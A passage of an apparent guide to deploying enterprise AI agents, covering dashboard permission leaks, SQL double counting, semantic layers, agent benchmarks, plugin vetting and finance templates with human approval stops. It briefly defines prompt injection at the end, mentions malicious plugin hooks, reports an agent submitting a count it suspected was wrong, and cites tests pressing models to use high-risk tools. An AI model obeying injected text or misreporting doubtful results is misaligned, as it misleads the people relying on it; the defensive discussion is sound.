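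Some settings are easy to misread. An empty list of allowed email domains lets employees connect accounts from any domain, but an empty list of allowed Google shared drives blocks every shared drive. "Disable new actions" applies only to actions that OpenAI adds later and leaves the current ones on. If a plugin contains only skills, an employee may be able to use it even when their role shows it as disabled.

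Apps are enabled by default in ChatGPT Business, while most new ones are disabled by default in Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI has withdrawn administrator-managed sync, so a company that relied on its sync settings has to review the controls on live access. OpenAI recommends that, after any change, an employee ask for one permitted item and one restricted item in new requests. The request for the restricted item matters more, because a connector with no restrictions would still return the permitted one.

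### When permissions end at the document

Suppose the sales manager is allowed to see all four regions, and each sales rep only one. The manager asks for a dashboard of last quarter's sales. The warehouse checks the manager's rights and correctly returns the totals for all four regions, with the orders behind each total. The manager then publishes the dashboard to the whole sales team.

OpenAI warns that publishing copies the data used in the analysis into the published site. When the North rep opens the dashboard, the site shows this copy, so the rep can see the other three regions, which the warehouse's row limits would have blocked. Every access check worked, but the last one ran before the manager chose who could read the site.

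Setting the dashboard to open on the reader's own region doesn't solve this, because the reader can change the filter. Tightening the rep's warehouse permissions afterwards doesn't solve it either. The same problem affects a spreadsheet with hidden rows or a chart that an agent posts in a team channel.

One remedy is to publish only totals. The agent has to calculate them before it builds the site, so that it never copies the individual orders. The North rep can't work out any other single region's sales from the company's total of $11.8 million. But if there were only two regions, and the North sold $4.1 million and the South $3.2 million, anyone who knew the North's figure could subtract it from the total of $7.3 million to get the South's. Averages have the same weakness when a group contains only one or two people.

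Another option is to restrict the audience. The manager can share the full dashboard only with people who may see all four regions, and publish a separate one for each region's reps. The safest way to build each regional version is through an account that can read only that region, so that a mistake in the agent's query can't bring in another region's orders. Any automatic updates need the same limits as the first version.

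The third remedy is to keep the data in the warehouse and have the dashboard query it with the reader's rights each time someone opens the page. The dashboard tool has to pass on the reader's identity, because a shared login would bring back the original problem. Database views, which are saved queries, can also cause it. In PostgreSQL, for example, an ordinary view reads the underlying tables with its owner's rights unless its creator chooses otherwise.

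With this last option, a rep who moves from the North to the South also sees the new region as soon as the warehouse permissions change. However, it puts more load on the warehouse, and two people who open the same link can see different totals. A label such as "Sales in the regions you can see" would keep the North rep from quoting $4.1 million as the company's sales.

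## Getting the right figure out of a data warehouse

An agent with the right permissions can still return the wrong number, because a data warehouse runs any valid query, whether or not it answers the user's question.

### From a question to a number

Suppose the manager asks for net sales on orders shipped last quarter. The agent has to:

1. find the tables that hold orders, shipments and refunds;
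2. choose a definition of net sales, and decide which date puts an order in the quarter;
3. write a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for querying databases;
4. run the query in the warehouse;
5. inspect the result, for example by comparing it with the previous quarter's;
6. explain the number, including the tables, dates and definition behind it.

Large warehouses often contain several tables that look right. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes an employee who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, such as whether they include logged-out users. Tang told VentureBeat that the model tends to be overconfident, picking a table and starting the analysis at once. The team got better results by instructing it to spend longer comparing tables first.

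Inspecting the result catches some mistakes. If a query returns no rows, OpenAI's agent looks for a bad filter or join and tries again. But Xu and colleagues list errors that don't produce such an obvious sign, including joins that repeat rows and empty values that the query doesn't handle. In SQL, for example, a filter for orders whose region is not "North" also drops every order with no region recorded.

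Sometimes a correct query returns a wrong figure because the underlying data are wrong. When an OpenAI employee asked why connector use had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had started on November 13.

### How a valid query gives $600,000

Suppose the company shipped 1,000 orders last quarter, each worth $500, for a total of $500,000. It sent 800 of the orders in one shipment each and the other 200 in two shipments each, so the shipments table has 800 + 400 = 1,200 rows.

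| Orders table: order | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | $500 |
| 2 | $500 |

| Shipments table: shipment | Order |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |

The shipping dates are in the shipments table, so the agent joins the two tables, pairing each order with its shipments:

```
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE s.shipped_on >= '2026-07-01'
  AND s.shipped_on <  '2026-10-01'
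```

The joined table has one row per shipment:

| Order | Amount | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | A |
| 2 | $500 | B |
| 2 | $500 | C |

Order 2 now appears twice, so the two orders add up to $1,500 instead of $1,000. For the quarter, the query adds 1,200 rows of $500 and returns $600,000. The database reports no error because the query is valid and the addition is correct.

The company also refunded $30,000 on these orders, and its definition of net sales subtracts refunds. The correct answer is therefore $470,000, but the agent could arrive at any of four totals:

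| | Each order counted once | Each order counted once per shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds ignored | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Refunds subtracted | $470,000 | $570,000 |

A semantic layer prevents the refund error by defining net sales as orders minus refunds. But an agent that reads this definition and then writes its own join can still report $570,000. If the manager asks whether that figure excludes refunds, the agent can truthfully answer yes, even though the figure is wrong.

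The agent can catch the double counting by comparing the number of rows in the joined table with the number of distinct order numbers. Here it would find 1,200 rows but only 1,000 orders, so adding up the amounts would count some orders more than once. It can also total the orders table without the join, which here gives $500,000. Filtering by shipping date can only remove orders, so a higher result must be wrong.

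The repaired query uses the shipments table only to decide whether an order belongs in the quarter:

```
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM shipments s
  WHERE s.order_id = o.order_id
    AND s.shipped_on >= '2026-07-01'
    AND s.shipped_on <  '2026-10-01')
```

This returns $500,000, and subtracting refunds gives $470,000. Keeping the join and using `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` instead would return $500, because it adds each different amount only once and every order here is worth $500.

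A second agent can look for errors that a fixed test doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) uses one to challenge the assumptions behind its data agent's answers before employees see them. This raised accuracy by 6% on the company's own test questions, but used 32% more tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) and made answers 72% slower.

### What a semantic layer can enforce

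Besides the formula for net sales, a semantic layer can record which table is authoritative for which questions, how tables join, and how to read ambiguous words (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026, *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*). "Region," for example, might mean the customer's region or the store's. The layer also needs a rule for inventory, because adding up 30 daily stock counts would count the same goods 30 times.

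The layer can be a document that the model reads, in which case the model still has to apply the rules correctly. It can also be software that writes the SQL itself when the agent asks for, for example, "net sales by region". *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) includes limits on permitted joins and filters in its definition of a semantic layer. Such software can therefore also prevent the $600,000 error, provided someone has recorded that an order can have several shipments. *GROUND* (2026) cautions that some steps still depend on the model's judgement, such as recognising that a measure has no definition or asking the user what they meant.

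dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, compared its product with SQL written directly by models, using 11 questions about an insurance company's data. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives the overall results for the basic set-up as 72.7% for the semantic layer and 64.5% for direct SQL. Three of the questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express, according to dbt Labs' *Repeated runs on selected models*. The other eight make up 72.7% of the 11, so the layer got everything right that it was able to answer.

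dbt Labs then prepared the data further, so that the layer could handle all 11 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2% with the layer and 90.0% with direct SQL. As Rumiantsau and Fokeev note, the layer usually failed by refusing to answer, while direct SQL failed by giving a confident wrong number. A manager who gets a refusal can ask an analyst, but one who gets a wrong number may put it in a report.

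Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another semantic-layer vendor. They tested the document form with three models on 100 questions about a retailer. Each model had one attempt per question and could not explore the data or check its work. With only the list of tables and columns, the models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly. Adding a four-kilobyte document of definitions raised this to about 68%.

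### OpenAI's Data agent

OpenAI launched its Data agent on September 10, 2026, as a plugin for ChatGPT Work. It queries warehouses and databases such as Snowflake, Databricks, Google BigQuery, Amazon Redshift and MongoDB, and can add files from Google Drive or SharePoint. It takes definitions from semantic layers (including dbt's), GitHub code and existing dashboards. It can build its own dashboards or create them in a tool the company already uses, such as Tableau or Power BI.

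OpenAI strongly recommends setting up at least a warehouse plugin, a semantic layer, and ChatGPT Sites for publishing the results. A separate dashboard tool is optional. A company with no semantic layer can start with a "context skill", a saved set of instructions that can include key definitions. An employee can create one for themselves, a team, or the whole company. Personal skills are risky for shared measures, because two managers who save different definitions of net sales will get different totals from the same question.

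Users get better answers if they name the source, measure, period and comparison they want. OpenAI advises them to check the source, period, filters and definition before relying on a result, and to have the agent compare those details if the figure differs from an existing report. These checks are useful, but they would not catch the error in the query that gave $570,000. A company should add the test for repeated rows to the agent's instructions, since few managers would think to ask for it.

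Nearly all of OpenAI's product team uses data agents in ChatGPT Work, as does more than two-thirds of its go-to-market organisation, which includes sales. OpenAI credits this adoption to its data team, which first wrote shared definitions, set access rules and added safeguards for sensitive data. OpenAI's announcement does not include a figure for the agents' accuracy.

Xu and colleagues describe how the company's earlier in-house agent finds its way around the warehouse. It draws on six kinds of information:

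- table structures and past queries;
- descriptions written by experts;
- the code that produces each table;
- company documents and messages;
- corrections saved from earlier conversations;
- live queries, when the other information is missing or old.

The code can reveal differences that column names don't show, such as whether a table covers all ChatGPT traffic or only part of it. Saved corrections also make the agent faster. In one example, it finished a question in 1 minute 22 seconds with them, but was still working after 22 minutes without them.

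When a question is unclear, the in-house agent asks for clarification. If it gets no reply, it makes an assumption, such as taking "business growth" to mean growth over the last 7 or 30 days. It lists its assumptions with the answer and links to the query results, so an employee can see which period it chose.

### Contracts that can block a query

A semantic layer defines what a figure means, but a company may also want to limit what people use it for. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server built for this. Each dataset comes with a data contract, a machine-readable document that describes its columns and their meanings, the permitted joins and the terms of use.

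The server has four tools, which let an agent search for a dataset, read its details and contract, request access for a stated purpose, and run a query. Before running the query, the server confirms that the user has access, and a language model compares the query and its purpose with the contract and the company's policies. If the model finds a conflict, the server blocks the query.

In the first of three demonstrations, a user asked, "Who are our top customers?" The agent found the customer data but had to wait for the dataset's owner to approve access. In the second, the question was about support tickets, and the system granted access automatically because the data weren't sensitive. In the third, a user who already had access to the customer data asked for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign. The server refused because the contract didn't allow that use.

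This is stricter than ordinary permissions, which would have let the third user export the file. But the agent infers the purpose from what the user writes, so someone who asked for the top customers without mentioning a campaign might get the same list and send the emails anyway.

Tonnarelli and colleagues demonstrated the system at a conference and in a webinar, then surveyed 16 data professionals, but they did not measure how often it produced correct figures or blocked the right queries. Ten respondents said they would accept only small, rare errors in production, and three wanted close to 100% reliability. Some warned against letting a language model make security decisions, which is a fair objection to a design that uses one to judge purpose.

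### How often agents get the figure right

Snowflake (2026), which sells a data warehouse, tested AI agents on what it calls complex enterprise queries. Its own agents, CoCo and CoWork, answered 83% correctly with Cortex Sense, a system that learns a company's definitions from past queries, dashboards and other records. Without it, they answered 47% correctly. Leading coding agents connected through Snowflake's MCP server answered 23% correctly.

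Only the difference between 47% and 83% shows the effect of Cortex Sense. The coding agents differed from Snowflake's in more than their access to definitions, so the 23% result doesn't show that MCP connections are inaccurate. Snowflake ran the test itself to promote a product that was not yet on general sale, and it didn't publish the questions or say how many there were.

A fuller account from Snowflake helps explain the low scores. The company's hand-written definitions covered less than 5% of its 9,685 tables, so most questions fell outside them. On a set of hard questions, Cortex Sense raised accuracy from 24.1% to 86.3%. It also cut the cost per query from $1.76 with the coding agent to $0.59, excluding initial indexing, because the agent no longer had to inspect dozens of tables.

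Anthropic reports a similar gap in its own warehouse. Claude answered at most 21% of the company's test questions correctly without skills, and more than 95% with them. The skills direct Claude to the semantic layer first, then to reference documents on particular tables. Anthropic sells Claude and wrote the questions, so a company with less orderly data shouldn't expect 95%.

Even 95% accuracy is less reassuring for a dashboard than for a single answer. If a dashboard has ten figures, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In practice, errors often share a cause, so one wrong definition may make several figures wrong.

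Public benchmarks let outsiders compare models on the same questions, but some of the older ones have serious faults. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of database queries, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. It also cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the test's published reference queries.

Tomitsuka and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a food-delivery company, so they knew the true answers. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) simulated the events that change a company's data over time, such as a new refund policy or a replaced table. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) made public data as untidy as the data six companies had described to them.

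| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best result | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Answer 104 questions that each span several databases | GPT-5.5, 57% | Wrong calculation, or a faulty plan for it |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | Complete 210 tasks in a 235-table warehouse, including forecasts and fraud decisions | Claude Opus 5.5, 34.8% solved | Wrong record, quantity or objective |
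| Zhang and colleagues | Answer 256 questions using tables and company documents | Claude Opus 5.5, 88.8% | Missed rule, outdated table or incomplete filter |

The 34.8% is a poor guide to ordinary reporting, because it includes forecasts and decisions such as which accounts to ban. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90.0 points out of 100 on finance tasks and 84.6 on dashboards, but 35.3 on forecasts. Other models did much worse on dashboards. Of all the dashboard data with the required structure, 66.9% scored zero for its values.

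In the tests by Ma and colleagues, agents usually found the right data and then miscalculated. One agent averaged the books' average ratings instead of averaging all the reviews. If one book has a single 5-star review and another has 99 reviews of 3 stars, the first method gives 4.0 and the second gives 3.02. Another agent searched for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". A language model sorted the errors into types, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only 20 of 30 cases, so the exact share of each type is uncertain.

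Dates caused a less visible error in SynthCorp. One question was how many customers had Bronze loyalty status on August 21. The company changed some customers' status on August 26, and the main table kept only the new values. Claude Opus 5.5 used that table in all 12 attempts and counted 880 customers, while the history table gave the correct count of 826. A regional sales figure can be wrong in the same way if the company moves a customer from the North to the South after the quarter ends.

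Successful agents often checked their rules against other records. In one Argo-Bench task, the agent had to work out which customers were members when they received an offer. GPT-6.1 Sol first used the dates on their contracts, then found that 1,057 of the orders this rule counted as members' orders had received no member benefit. It started over and got the right table. In another task, GPT-6 Astra noticed that its count might measure the wrong thing but submitted it anyway.

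### Whether better models will still need definitions

A semantic layer takes work to maintain, and better models might make it unnecessary. Anthropic warns that companies often build infrastructure to compensate for weaknesses that later models don't have.

The best evidence for this view comes from SynthCorp, where Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when it saw only the tables' structure and 88.8% when it could also search files and documents. Removing the ready-made glossary changed the models' accuracy by less than three points, because the stronger models found the same definitions in the documents. Ma and colleagues likewise found that removing their descriptions of the data and hints about its faults changed accuracy by at most five points.

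Software can also extract definitions without people writing them. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that an automated system answered all 11 of dbt's questions correctly in each of 20 runs. The result comes from the system's vendor and covers few questions, but it shows that hand-written definitions aren't always necessary.

However, the models in SynthCorp mostly found definitions that someone had already written down. Of the facts they needed, 91% came with the name of the relevant table, column or code, and 93% of the documents contained SQL snippets. Real company documents rarely include this much technical detail.

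Anthropic and Snowflake got different results from automatic definitions. When Anthropic had a model write them from raw tables and past queries, the results were worse than with a smaller set curated by people. The generated definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities the company wanted to remove. Snowflake found that its Cortex Sense matched its data scientists' hand-written definitions on an early test and then beat them by ten points. But Cortex Sense built on those definitions, and it relies on people to settle conflicts it can't resolve. For example, it found dozens of definitions of "daily active users" at Snowflake, and employees had to explain which team used which.

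Future models will probably be better at finding written rules and detecting numbers that don't fit, but they can't find a decision the company hasn't made. For example, if a customer returns a September order in October, the refund could reasonably reduce either third-quarter or fourth-quarter sales, so someone at the company has to choose.

### Testing the agent on the company's own questions

A company can measure an agent's accuracy with questions whose answers it already knows. OpenAI's data team pairs each test question with a handwritten query, runs the agent's query, and compares the results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. Anthropic has found that a few dozen questions per topic are enough, and initially required a score of about 90% before a department could launch the agent.

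The correct answer to each test question must stay the same. The answer to a question about "last quarter" changes every three months, and late refunds can change even an old quarter's total. Anthropic therefore ties each question to the data as of a fixed date, or checks the agent's query instead of the number.

Companies also need to repeat the tests when their data change. Anthropic's accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month because its instructions no longer matched its tables. It now keeps the two together, and about 90% of changes to its data models include an update to the instructions.

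A company can use the same questions to choose a model. ClickHouse, a database company, compared 28 models on warehouse questions, and the top-ranked model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

The test set should include awkward cases as well as common questions, because an agent could get every simple total right and still fail on the awkward ones. For net sales, it needs at least one order with two shipments, one with no region, and one refunded after the quarter ended.

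## Packaging a task so that the agent delivers a finished document

A correct net sales figure fills only one cell of the sales manager's quarterly review. A plugin contains the instructions for producing the rest of the review, so that everyone in the department gets the same kind of document without typing those instructions into every request.

### Inside a plugin

A plugin for Claude is a folder of files, much of it plain text that an administrator can read without being a programmer. Anthropic lists the main parts in its documentation, and many plugins also include templates and scripts.

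| Part | What it contributes | What to inspect before installing |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The plugin's name, version and description | The publisher, and whether the company already has a plugin with that name |
| Skills | Instructions for each kind of task | Definitions, permitted sources, and the points where the agent must stop for approval |
| Connector settings | Addresses of MCP servers, or programs to start on the employee's computer | Every address and program, and every tool that can change data |
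| Hooks | Commands that run at fixed moments, such as after every edit | What each command does, which files it reads and where it sends them |
| Templates and scripts | Slide layouts, spreadsheet formats, and code for repeated steps | Old figures, hidden slides, and numbers typed in where a formula belongs |
| Subagents | Additional models that take on parts of the task | Which tools each one has, especially tools that write |

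Claude sees the name and description of every skill on every turn, but loads the full text only when it uses the skill. A vague description can lead it to load the wrong skill or none. Hooks run automatically rather than relying on the model's judgement. A company could use one to recalculate a workbook after each edit, but a malicious hook could copy the workbook to an outsider's server.

A short skill for valuing a company might look like this:

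```
name: peer-comparison                   ← always visible to the model
description: Value a company by
  comparing it with listed competitors

Inputs: target company, 5 to 8 peers,   ← loaded when the model
  valuation date                          uses the skill
Method: multiply the target's earnings
  by the median multiple of the peers
Evidence: give a source for every number
Approval: stop after the workbook and
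  wait for a banker
Check: totals agree; no typed-over formulas
```

*Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) recommends separate headings of this kind for inputs, permissions, approvals, evidence and checks, because a reviewer can easily miss a rule in a long paragraph. The headings also make gaps visible, so an administrator can ask why a skill has no "Approval" line.

### Vetting a plugin

Installing a plugin for Claude Code gives someone else's code full access to the employee's terminal, files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) warns that nobody vets these plugins centrally. Publishers don't sign the code to prove where it came from, and no sandbox restricts what it can do.

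Anthropic reserves certain marketplace names for itself, so an employee can tell its official catalogue from a stranger's. But a plugin from any marketplace can run code with the employee's privileges. In Cowork, too, a plugin can start a program on the employee's computer. Administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can restrict which plugins employees install, or can turn off these local programs, according to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Cowork*.

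OpenAI screens plugins before listing them in its public directory. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Plugins*, developers must verify their identity, describe each tool accurately and label any that change or delete data. Wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. A company still has to decide whether it wants everything in an approved plugin. OpenAI's own Data plugin, for example, has 20 skills and 38 apps, and a team that only needs sales dashboards probably has no use for most of the apps.

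A plugin made up of skills and a few remote connectors takes an hour or two to read. Reviewing hooks and local programs requires a programmer, and if the company doesn't have one to spare, it is safer to do without them.

### From a target list to a slide deck

A single package can cover a task that produces several documents. In May 2026, Anthropic released ten finance templates for jobs such as reconciling accounts, closing the books and preparing pitchbooks, the presentations in which investment banks propose deals to clients. In an example from Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, a banker gives the pitch template a list of target companies, and it returns a comparison model in Excel, a draft pitchbook in PowerPoint and a cover note for Outlook.

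*Pitch Agent*, an unofficial guide that quotes the template's instructions, breaks the job for one company into nine steps:

1. Confirm the company and the proposed deal, then choose 5 to 8 similar listed companies and 5 to 10 past acquisitions.
2. Write an overview of the company and the reasons for a deal.
3. Fetch share prices, past deals and company filings through a connector to the S&P Capital IQ database.
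4. Build tables comparing the company with its peers and with the past acquisitions.
5. Model a purchase by an investor who borrows much of the price.
6. Forecast the company's accounts, and estimate its value from its future cash flows.
7. Chart the lowest, median and highest value from each method.
8. Copy the results into the bank's PowerPoint template.
9. Check that totals agree and that footnotes and dates are consistent.

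The agent must stop for a banker's review after finishing the workbook and again after finishing the deck. Every result in the workbook must be a live formula that traces back to an input, and the agent marks any number without a source as "UNSOURCED".

The comparison in step 4 is simple arithmetic. Say the target earns $50 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and its five peers are worth 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22 times their own earnings on that measure. The median is 10, so the target is worth 10 × $50 million = $500 million. Two choices went into that number, and different ones would have changed it:

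| | Median of the peers | Mean of the peers |
|---|---|---|
| All five peers | $500 million | $600 million |
| Without the most expensive peer | $475 million | $475 million |

The fifth peer might be worth 22 times its earnings because it is growing quickly, or because someone has just made a bid for it. A banker who knows the industry can tell whether it belongs in the comparison. The best time to check is when the agent stops after the workbook, because it hasn't yet built any slides around the $500 million.

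The finance plugins' skills run in ordinary chat, but Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins* warns that their subagents don't. Anthropic's examples of what subagents do in these templates include choosing comparable companies and checking the method. Two analysts with the same plugin could therefore produce similar-looking workbooks, only one of which was checked separately.

### One edit changes every later document

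If someone changes "median" to "mean" in the skill, every later pitchbook for the same company will show a valuation of $600 million, even if the banker never hears about the edit. The check in step 9 won't catch the change, because the formulas still work and the totals still agree.

An edit like this can spread quickly. When an administrator uploads a plugin, it automatically overwrites any existing plugin with the same name, according to Anthropic's *Manage Cowork plugins for your organization*. With the "auto-install" setting, Claude Desktop installs a plugin on every employee's computer. It also syncs the company's plugin list at startup and periodically after that, according to Anthropic's *Plugins and connectors*.

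The finance templates come with two scripts for managing changes. One copies an edited skill into every agent that uses it, and the other reports an error if any copy differs from the original. Neither checks whether the skill's method is correct, so if the method is wrong, the first script copies it to every agent and the second reports no error.

A company should treat a skill like a formula in a shared financial model and have a second person approve each change. That person can compare the results of the old and new versions on a few past jobs, which here would show $500 million becoming $600 million. Recording the plugin's version number in each document also helps. If someone finds the mistake in March, the company can look up which pitchbooks contain it.

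### Running the template without an analyst

A bank can install the pitch template as a plugin, which works alongside an analyst, or run it as what Anthropic calls a Managed Agent. A Managed Agent runs unattended, so it suits nightly jobs or work on many deals at once. Both versions use the same instructions and skills.

The unattended version divides the job among three subagents, named researcher, modeler and deck-writer. *Managed agent cookbooks*, the templates' deployment guide, specifies that only one of them can write files. One template can't call another directly. Instead, it issues a request, which a separate script delivers only to agents on a permitted list. The bank can also set permissions for each tool, and its compliance staff can inspect every tool call in a log. The bank has less of this control when the agent runs on an analyst's own computer.

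The unattended version has no banker who would have noticed the fifth peer. If the agent stops for approval at 2 a.m., the job waits until morning. Without that stop, the bank gets its slides by breakfast, but nobody has looked at the workbook behind them. An edited skill also does more damage overnight, because it can affect 30 pitchbooks before anyone opens the first.

For most banks, the sensible compromise is to have the agent build the workbooks overnight but still stop before making the slides. A banker can then review the peers for all 30 companies in one sitting.

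### What the templates are not supposed to do

According to the repository's own text, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), the ten agents draft models, memos and reconciliations for a qualified professional to review. They don't recommend investments, execute transactions, post to a ledger or approve new clients, and "every output is staged for human sign-off". Anthropic leaves the bank responsible for verifying the output and complying with the law.

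Some of these limits are stronger than others. The pitch agent has no email or messaging tools, so it can't send a draft to a client even if its instructions fail. Other limits depend on what the bank connects. Anthropic encourages firms to swap in their own connectors, and a connector to the accounting system may include a tool that posts entries. One of the month-end template's subagents is named `poster`, and a bank should check which tools it has before connecting it to a real ledger.

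Written instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent from using a tool it shouldn't. Liu gave eight models simulated tools, some of them high-risk, and pressed the models to use them. Skills usually reduced the number of attempts, but the effect varied by model. If an agent must never post to the ledger, the bank should give it a read-only connector.

### Why a finished document is harder to judge than an answer

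If someone asks an agent in a chat what the target is worth, it might reply, "About $500 million, using the median of five peers, one of which looks unusually expensive." The reader can immediately question that peer. In a pitchbook, the same estimate is a bar on a chart, while the peers are listed on another sheet of the workbook and the median is taken inside a formula. The warning may not appear at all, because a chart that reads a number from a cell doesn't necessarily show the "UNSOURCED" mark next to that number.

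Good formatting adds to the problem, because an agent's page looks the same whether its inputs came from audited accounts or a guess. A junior analyst who was unsure of a number often left a gap in the draft or a question in the margin.

Documents also have to keep working after delivery. Vals AI, which tests AI models, defined this for spreadsheets in a benchmark it has since archived, whose tasks would take an expert at least five hours. A usable workbook had to open cleanly in Excel, carry a changed input through every calculation and switch between scenarios from a single cell. A workbook can show the right value today and still fail this test. For instance, if the agent typed in $500 million instead of a formula, the value won't update when the client's earnings change.

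Claude can build decks with live links, which update the slides when the numbers behind them change. Slides a banker approved on Monday may therefore show different figures on Tuesday, so the bank should save a fixed copy of the approved version.

Finally, errors accumulate, as they did in the ten-figure dashboard. If a report has 40 figures, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about one report in three contains at least one wrong figure. A bank that produces 30 such reports overnight should expect about ten with a mistake. For 95% of its reports to be entirely right, each figure would need a 99.87% chance of being right, or about one error in every 780 figures.

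The result is different when errors share a cause. If an agent writes 100 reports with 40 figures each, and its only mistake is a bad exchange rate that spoils every figure in one report, 99% of the figures are still right but only one report needs correcting. A vendor's accuracy per figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents will need correcting.

### How agents score on finished work

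*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can test whether software works, but reports and presentations usually have no such test. Benchmarks of finished work therefore grade it against lists of criteria. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers write both the request and the criteria for grading the resulting spreadsheets and slides.

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on whole projects. They worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects, including a financial due diligence review, an audit and a set of legal contracts. Each has 6 to 21 subtasks. The agent builds on its own earlier files while new documents and client comments keep arriving.

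Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for the final delivery, 65.0 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 63.7. Claude scored at least 90 on half of the 150 subtasks, and no other agent did so on more than 36%. But Claude took much longer, averaging 10.5 hours per project compared with about two for GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven agents tested did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

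All seven agents scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the separate subtasks. On the due diligence project, Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks but only 54.6 on the final package. The agents were better at including everything than at making it usable, averaging 75.8 points for completeness and 54.4 for usability.

A document can look corrected when it isn't. When a client reduced a planned payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million, GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the payment schedule, which the rest of the calculation used. In the audit project, all seven agents responded to the reviewer's comments, but only four passed the check on carrying the changes into the other affected files.

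Claude also repaired one of its own errors. It had failed to submit a workbook of transactions, noticed this during the next subtask, and rebuilt all 3,327 rows. Its final score of 84.1 was the best on that project.

An AI model graded the work, and experts agreed with it on 446 of 478 decisions (93%), but those decisions covered only one agent's work on three projects. With only 11 projects, small differences between agents mean little. The drop from subtasks to final package is more convincing, because it appeared in 69 of the 77 combinations of agent and project.

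Finance has a longer-running test, Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark. When Anthropic released its templates in May, it advertised Claude Opus 4.7's score of 64.37% as industry-leading. That score is now out of date because Vals AI has moved to a harder version. In *Finance Agent v2* (2026), updated in June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31%. Scores are lower because the new questions draw on more documents and allow less rounding, and an answer that misses a critical fact gets no credit.

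Those percentages include partial credit. Under the stricter rule, in which an answer must pass every check, all the models scored below 46%. The stricter score comes closest to measuring how much of the work a person could use without correcting it, although the test grades written answers about company filings, not spreadsheets or slides. The hardest categories were financial modelling and past acquisitions, both of which the pitch template relies on. The best scores in those categories were no higher than 23%.

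Strict grading can also penalise a defensible answer. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The model answered that some of Centene's state-level plans did, but the company as a whole did not. The answer lost points because the three AI models grading it were checking for a plain no for both years.

### Whether skills improve the work

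*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written skills, checking the results with fixed tests. Every combination did better with skills, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. It rose from 40.5% to 53.0% on office tasks and from 19.1% to 33.3% on finance and economics tasks, where two in three attempts still failed.

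A typical skill probably helps less than this average gain suggests, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills with no more than three modules did better than longer ones, so a company shouldn't paste its whole procedures manual into a single skill.

Agents were bad at writing their own skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8% of the tasks without skills, 66.5% with the experts' skills and about 35% with skills it had written itself. Sometimes it never opened its own skills, and sometimes they contained errors stated as fact. Anthropic had similar trouble when it let a model write the definitions for its data warehouse.

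Even a good skill may not suit every model. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 87 tasks with three models in three agent programs. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and program and hurt others. Some agents got stuck on a recommended procedure that they couldn't carry out or adapt. A company that switches models should therefore test its skills again by running tasks with and without them.

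Rewriting a skill more clearly may reduce serious mistakes. Liu reorganised eight public skills under headings like those in the example above, and the rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. However, the tasks were invented, AI models judged the results, and the rewrites may have added rules that the originals lacked. When Liu compared the headings with ordinary text containing similar information, the scores hardly differed. The headings mostly help the people who review the skill.

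When a task needs several skills, it helps to tell the agent how their outputs depend on each other. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. Listing which file each step needs worked better than only giving the order. For tasks with five or six skills, it was also 3 to 12 percentage points better than a plan that set a goal for each stage. In the pitch template, such a list would show that the slides depend on the chart, the chart on the comparison table, and the table on the choice of peers. If the banker removes the fifth peer, the agent can see that it has to redo the table, chart and slides.

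## Guarding against hostile text and unwanted actions

An agent takes instructions from its user and its skills, but it also reads emails, support tickets and web pages, and the model receives all of it as text. Sometimes a sentence in one of those documents looks like an instruction, and the agent carries it out. This is called prompt injection, and anyone who can get text in front of the agent can attempt it.

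### Three conditions for a leak

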